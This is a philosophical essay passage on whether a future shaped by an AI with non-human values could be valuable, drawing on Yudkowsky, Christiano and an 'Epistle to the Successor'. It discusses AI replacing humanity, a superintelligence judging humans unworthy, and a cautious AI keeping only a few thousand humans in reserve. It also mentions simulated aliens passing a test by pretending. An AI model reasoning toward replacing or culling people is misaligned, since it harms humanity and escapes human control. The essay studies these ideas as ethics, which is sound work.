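Some human goods seem to add to a future's value, while others seem necessary for it to have any. A future without dancing would be a little worse than one with it, but a future in which nobody was conscious might be worth nothing, however much art and knowledge it contained. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore convincing for some values and exaggerated for others. It isn't obvious whether it holds for boredom, since someone who thinks only pleasure matters would be satisfied with one perfect experience that never ended.

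Plenty of people lack an ordinary human value and live good lives, but this doesn't show that the claim is exaggerated. A man with no sense of humour can be an excellent neighbour, but he lives among people who have one, and he can't remove jokes from the world. A superintelligent AI with no sense of humour could redesign everything to promote what it did value, and might get rid of jokes simply because they took up time.

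Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the AI replaces us, because the future would then consist mostly of the AI's own life. It is weaker if the AI looks after us. An AI that never got bored could still learn that humans do, just as a vet can learn which smells a dog enjoys. If it cared about our getting what we want, it would give us variety even though it had no use for variety itself. It would not need to share all our values, but it would need at least that concern for us, which training might fail to instill.

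Yudkowsky thinks a future without human values would be worth almost nothing, and Forethought thinks the same about a future that fixed our current values in place. These views are more compatible than they seem, because Yudkowsky also wants successors to inherit what he calls our metamorals, the standards by which we revise our other values. People used such standards when they turned against slavery. An AI that inherited them could change its mind about a great deal without abandoning what we care about. The remaining dispute is whether an AI that started with other values and standards would arrive at even roughly the same values.

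### When other values would be good enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes up this possibility in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He asks which AIs we should be happy to hand the world to even if we had failed to give them our values. He separates this from the question of which AIs can suffer, because an AI could deserve our compassion and still want a future that we would find worthless.

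Christiano thinks people who would welcome almost any AI successor are picturing AIs as our children. He finds it just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create. We can imagine our AI descendants spreading through the universe and making some strange kind of art, but we can equally well imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of some strange kind of profit. This is a good answer to Sutton. Parents can let their children go because children are born with most of their parents' feelings and grow up among other people. More parents would want the button if their children were less likely to share those feelings.

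We might also be easy to fool. Christiano worries that people will sympathise with AIs because the AIs are good at seeming sympathetic, a skill companies will have commercial reasons to encourage. People already become fond of film characters, so fondness for an AI is not enough reason to put it in charge.

He considers a test based on reciprocity. Suppose we could grow an alien civilisation inside a computer simulation until it was able to create simulated civilisations of its own. We might then hand over the world to it only if it would have done the same for a civilisation it had simulated. The aliens' tastes could be nothing like ours, but we would know that they were willing to treat others as they hoped to be treated. However, aliens who guessed that they were in a simulation could pass the test by pretending. Even sincere aliens might be generous to civilisations they thought worthy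 but indifferent to the one that had created them.

### How a superintelligence might judge humanity

An AI with its own values might also decide whether humanity was worth keeping. If it were sentient, it might give special weight to how we had treated other sentient beings, including AIs, and count factory farming against us. It could conclude, as Williams's aliens do, that humanity was not worth keeping. Forethought considers the related worry that AIs might discover moral truths so strange that acting on them would be bad by human standards.

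*Epistle to the Successor* is a letter that gives a superior AI reasons not to replace us. One is that the nature of the self is still confusing, and the AI's identity may at some deep level be entangled with ours. If so, it might harm itself by harming us. The letter concedes that an AI might instead find strong arguments for why we should cede our existence to it.

Another reason appeals to the AI's interest in learning. An AI that is about to convert planets into computers should expect to know much more later. It might discover a reason to want advanced biological life on Earth, and by then it could be too late. This is the best argument in the letter, because an AI could accept it without loving humans, as long as it cared about avoiding mistakes it could not undo.

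But the argument protects very few of us, because preserving an option doesn't require preserving everyone who is alive. A cautious AI could keep a few thousand humans in a reserve, store some frozen embryos in case those humans died out, and use the rest of the Earth for something else.
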